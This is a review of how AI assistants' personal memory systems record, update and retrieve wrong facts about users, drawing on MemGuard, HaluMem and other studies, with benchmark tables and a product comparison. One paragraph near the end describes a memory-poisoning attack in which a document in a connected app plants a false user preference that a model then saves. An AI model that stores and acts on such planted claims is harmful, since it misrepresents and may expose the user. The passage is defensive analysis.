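A model can invent an entry, for instance by recording that a user works at Google when the conversation never mentioned a job. It can also store a guess as a fact. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "I've been stressed at work lately", which the memory records as "User has anxiety disorder". Even accurate entries can lead to a false answer. If someone asks for the user's blood type and the closest entries mention exercise and a health check-up, the model may treat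 them as evidence and answer "O+".

Ha and colleagues wrote these examples to show another model how to classify errors, so they are not observed cases. Errors in real entries seem less dramatic. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT's older system had saved about volunteers. The system had saved 96% of these memories without being asked. GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as things users had stated, directly or in different words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. The 4% may be too high, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

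Small error rates matter more when a prompt contains many entries. If 9% of entries have weak or no support and the software inserts 20 at random, about 85% of prompts will contain at least one such entry. Most of these entries will do little harm, since a wrong guess about music rarely affects an answer about tax.

An assistant can also turn its own mistake into a memory. In an example from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the assistant mentions the user's supportive friends Linda and Mark. The user thanks it and names Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

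To find out where such errors begin, Ha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems had given about long conversations in the LoCoMo benchmark. When the conversation contained the right answer, 63.8% of the errors arose in retrieval, because the software missed the relevant entry or ranked it too low. When the conversation didn't contain an answer and the system should have abstained, 97.7% of the errors arose in writing.

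The 97.7% figure is probably too high. GPT-5.2 first checked whether any stored entry, however loosely related, could have prompted the answer. If one could have, the procedure counted a writing error. Retrieved entries come from the store, so the blood type example would probably count as a writing error even though both entries were accurate.

### Errors in writing, updating and answering

HaluMem tests each step separately. Chen and colleagues generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 fictional users, listed the facts that a memory system should record, and wrote 3,467 questions. They also had the assistant make false remarks about the user that the user never confirmed, to see whether the system would store them. GPT-4o judged the results:

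| System | Expected facts stored | Accuracy of entries | False remarks rejected | Updates made correctly | Answers correct | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% | 19.3% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
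| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.0% |

The accuracy score gives half credit to partly supported entries, so even in the best system at least 38% of entries contained something unsupported. Most of the errors were in entries the systems were not expected to write. Entries about the expected facts scored 86–92%, while the rest scored only about 4–15%, an estimate derived from the published totals. A stricter rule about what to save might therefore remove many false entries.

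MemOS stored more of the expected facts than any other system tested, but it also accepted more than half of the assistant's false remarks. When Chen and colleagues lengthened the histories with irrelevant conversation, it accepted 71% of them.

Systems rarely made a false update, but they missed between 37% and 94% of the changes they should have made. Often they had never stored the original fact, so there was nothing to revise. When they had stored it, a missed update could leave a false entry in memory, such as an old job title after a promotion.

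Several HaluMem researchers also worked on MemOS, the top scorer, and the test conversations are artificial. Later systems store facts much more reliably. *MemReader* (2026) reports storing 96.57% of the expected facts and making 94.55% of updates correctly on HaluMem, although MemOS still gave the most correct answers. On a different test, *TRUSTMEM* (2026) found omissions in 8.08% of memory updates and hallucinations in only 0.01%. Omissions are more common because a summary has to leave things out.

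### What MemGuard's safeguards changed

Ha and colleagues designed MemGuard to stop a model from treating different kinds of memory entry as interchangeable. For example, a memory might record that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better, and that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. A question about headaches may retrieve the friend's experience but not the warning.

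The system keeps stable facts, dated events and habits in separate stores. A model assigns each statement to one store, then rereads the conversation for anything it missed. The software compares new entries only with similar ones in the same store, so an event can't overwrite a stable fact.

To answer a question, the model estimates how useful each store will be and divides up the retrieval accordingly. With room for 20 entries and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it would take 14, 4 and 2. It then follows recorded links between entries, such as "contradicts", and ranks what it finds by

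score = similarity to the question × 0.85^(d − 1)

where d is the number of links followed. A link could bring in the asthma warning even if its wording doesn't resemble the question.

Ha and colleagues ran MemGuard on HaluMem with GPT-4.1-mini, and repeated the test with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data:

| Measure | Best earlier system | MemGuard, GPT-4.1-mini | MemGuard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
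| Expected facts stored | 74.1% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy of entries | 61.9% | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Updates made correctly | 62.1% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| Answers correct | 67.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| Answers wrong | 15.2% | 16.3% | 16.9% |

MemGuard wrote more accurate entries than any earlier system, but its answers were no better than those of MemOS. Ha and colleagues call the comparison conservative because the earlier systems used GPT-4o, which they consider stronger than MemGuard's model. But MemGuard's lead in accuracy shrank from 27.7 points to 12.7 when it used GPT-4o too. The first comparison also used a different judge, which may have helped MemGuard. The published results omit HaluMem's test of false remarks by the assistant, so they don't show whether MemGuard would have stored Mark as a friend.

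With GPT-4.1-mini, the retrieved entries covered about 90% of the facts needed, but only 59.5% of the answers were correct. Much of the remaining problem therefore lies in how the model uses the entries. The test itself may also contribute, because the instructions limited answers to about six words while the grader counted any missing detail as an omission.

On PerLTQA, another test of personal memory, using separate stores alone lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7% because related facts were split between them. Adding selective retrieval and links raised accuracy to 79.4%. The extra processing takes about 18 seconds for every ten entries, compared with 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

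The simpler method in *ConsistencyGate* (2026) queries the model several times about a proposed entry and stores the entry only if the average support passes a threshold. Like semantic entropy, this method can't catch a misreading that the model repeats every time.

Repeatedly rewriting a memory can also make it less reliable. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents did better when they could keep records of individual episodes than when they had to keep merging episodes into general lessons. The experiments tested lessons for solving puzzles, not personal facts, but background processes like ChatGPT's also revise a summary repeatedly. Keeping the original records lets a system correct a bad summary, though the records grow without limit.

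### What makes an entry checkable

A personal memory outlasts the conversation, but whether anyone can verify it depends on what the system records with each entry and what it shows the user. The table compares MemGuard's design with what OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their documentation:

| Feature | ChatGPT | Claude | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Sources may appear below an answer | Links to past chats that an answer refers to | No link to the original message |
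| Date | Revises entries as time passes | None described | Dates of the event and the conversation |
| Stated or inferred | No label described | No label described | Only a flag for uncertain entries |
| Correction | Users can correct the summary | Users can edit or delete each topic | Later statements can revise entries |
| Reply when nothing is stored | No score published with the 2026 update | No score in the documentation | "Not answerable", tested on LoCoMo |

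Links to sources are useful only if they are complete. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the listed sources may not include everything that shaped a response, and that the memory summary may omit details. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude's settings list everything in its memory. In both products, an entry can survive after the user deletes the chat it came from, which may leave nothing to check it against.

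Other systems lose the source of an entry. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing product, reports that Mem0 loses an entry's source when it updates the entry and that Memobase deletes sources, while Supermemory keeps the original passage. Even a perfect link to the source shows only that someone made the statement, and *Eywa* (2026) points out that a user may have been wrong or sarcastic.

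ChatGPT can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so text written by someone other than the user could influence what it remembers. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes an attack in which a document contains a false claim that the user prefers to disclose data publicly, and a model copies the claim into the user's profile. The proposed defence is to record where each claim came from and whether it is evidence or an inference, and to check this record before the agent states the claim as fact.

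Agent Zero Memory also keeps sourced facts apart from inferences. Such a label would have shown a reader that "anxiety disorder" was a guess, if the model had applied it correctly. Ha and colleagues checked 100 MemGuard entries by hand and found that the model had put 89 of them in the right one of its three categories. They did not test how well the model flags uncertain entries.

Users can correct mistakes in ChatGPT's and Claude's memories, but they have to notice them first. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) observes that users generally see what a memory contains at one moment, not what the system discarded or reinforced. ChatGPT partly addresses this on some plans with a version history for saved memories.

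Some LoCoMo questions are unanswerable, and a system should decline them because its memory lacks the answer. MemGuard responded correctly to 89.5% of these questions with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 68.8% for an earlier system, A-Mem. With GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 75.1% and 64.4%, so the result depends on the model that reads the notes as well as on the notes. Retrieving more entries raised MemGuard's overall accuracy but made it more likely to answer questions it should have declined, because some of the additional entries were only loosely related to the question.
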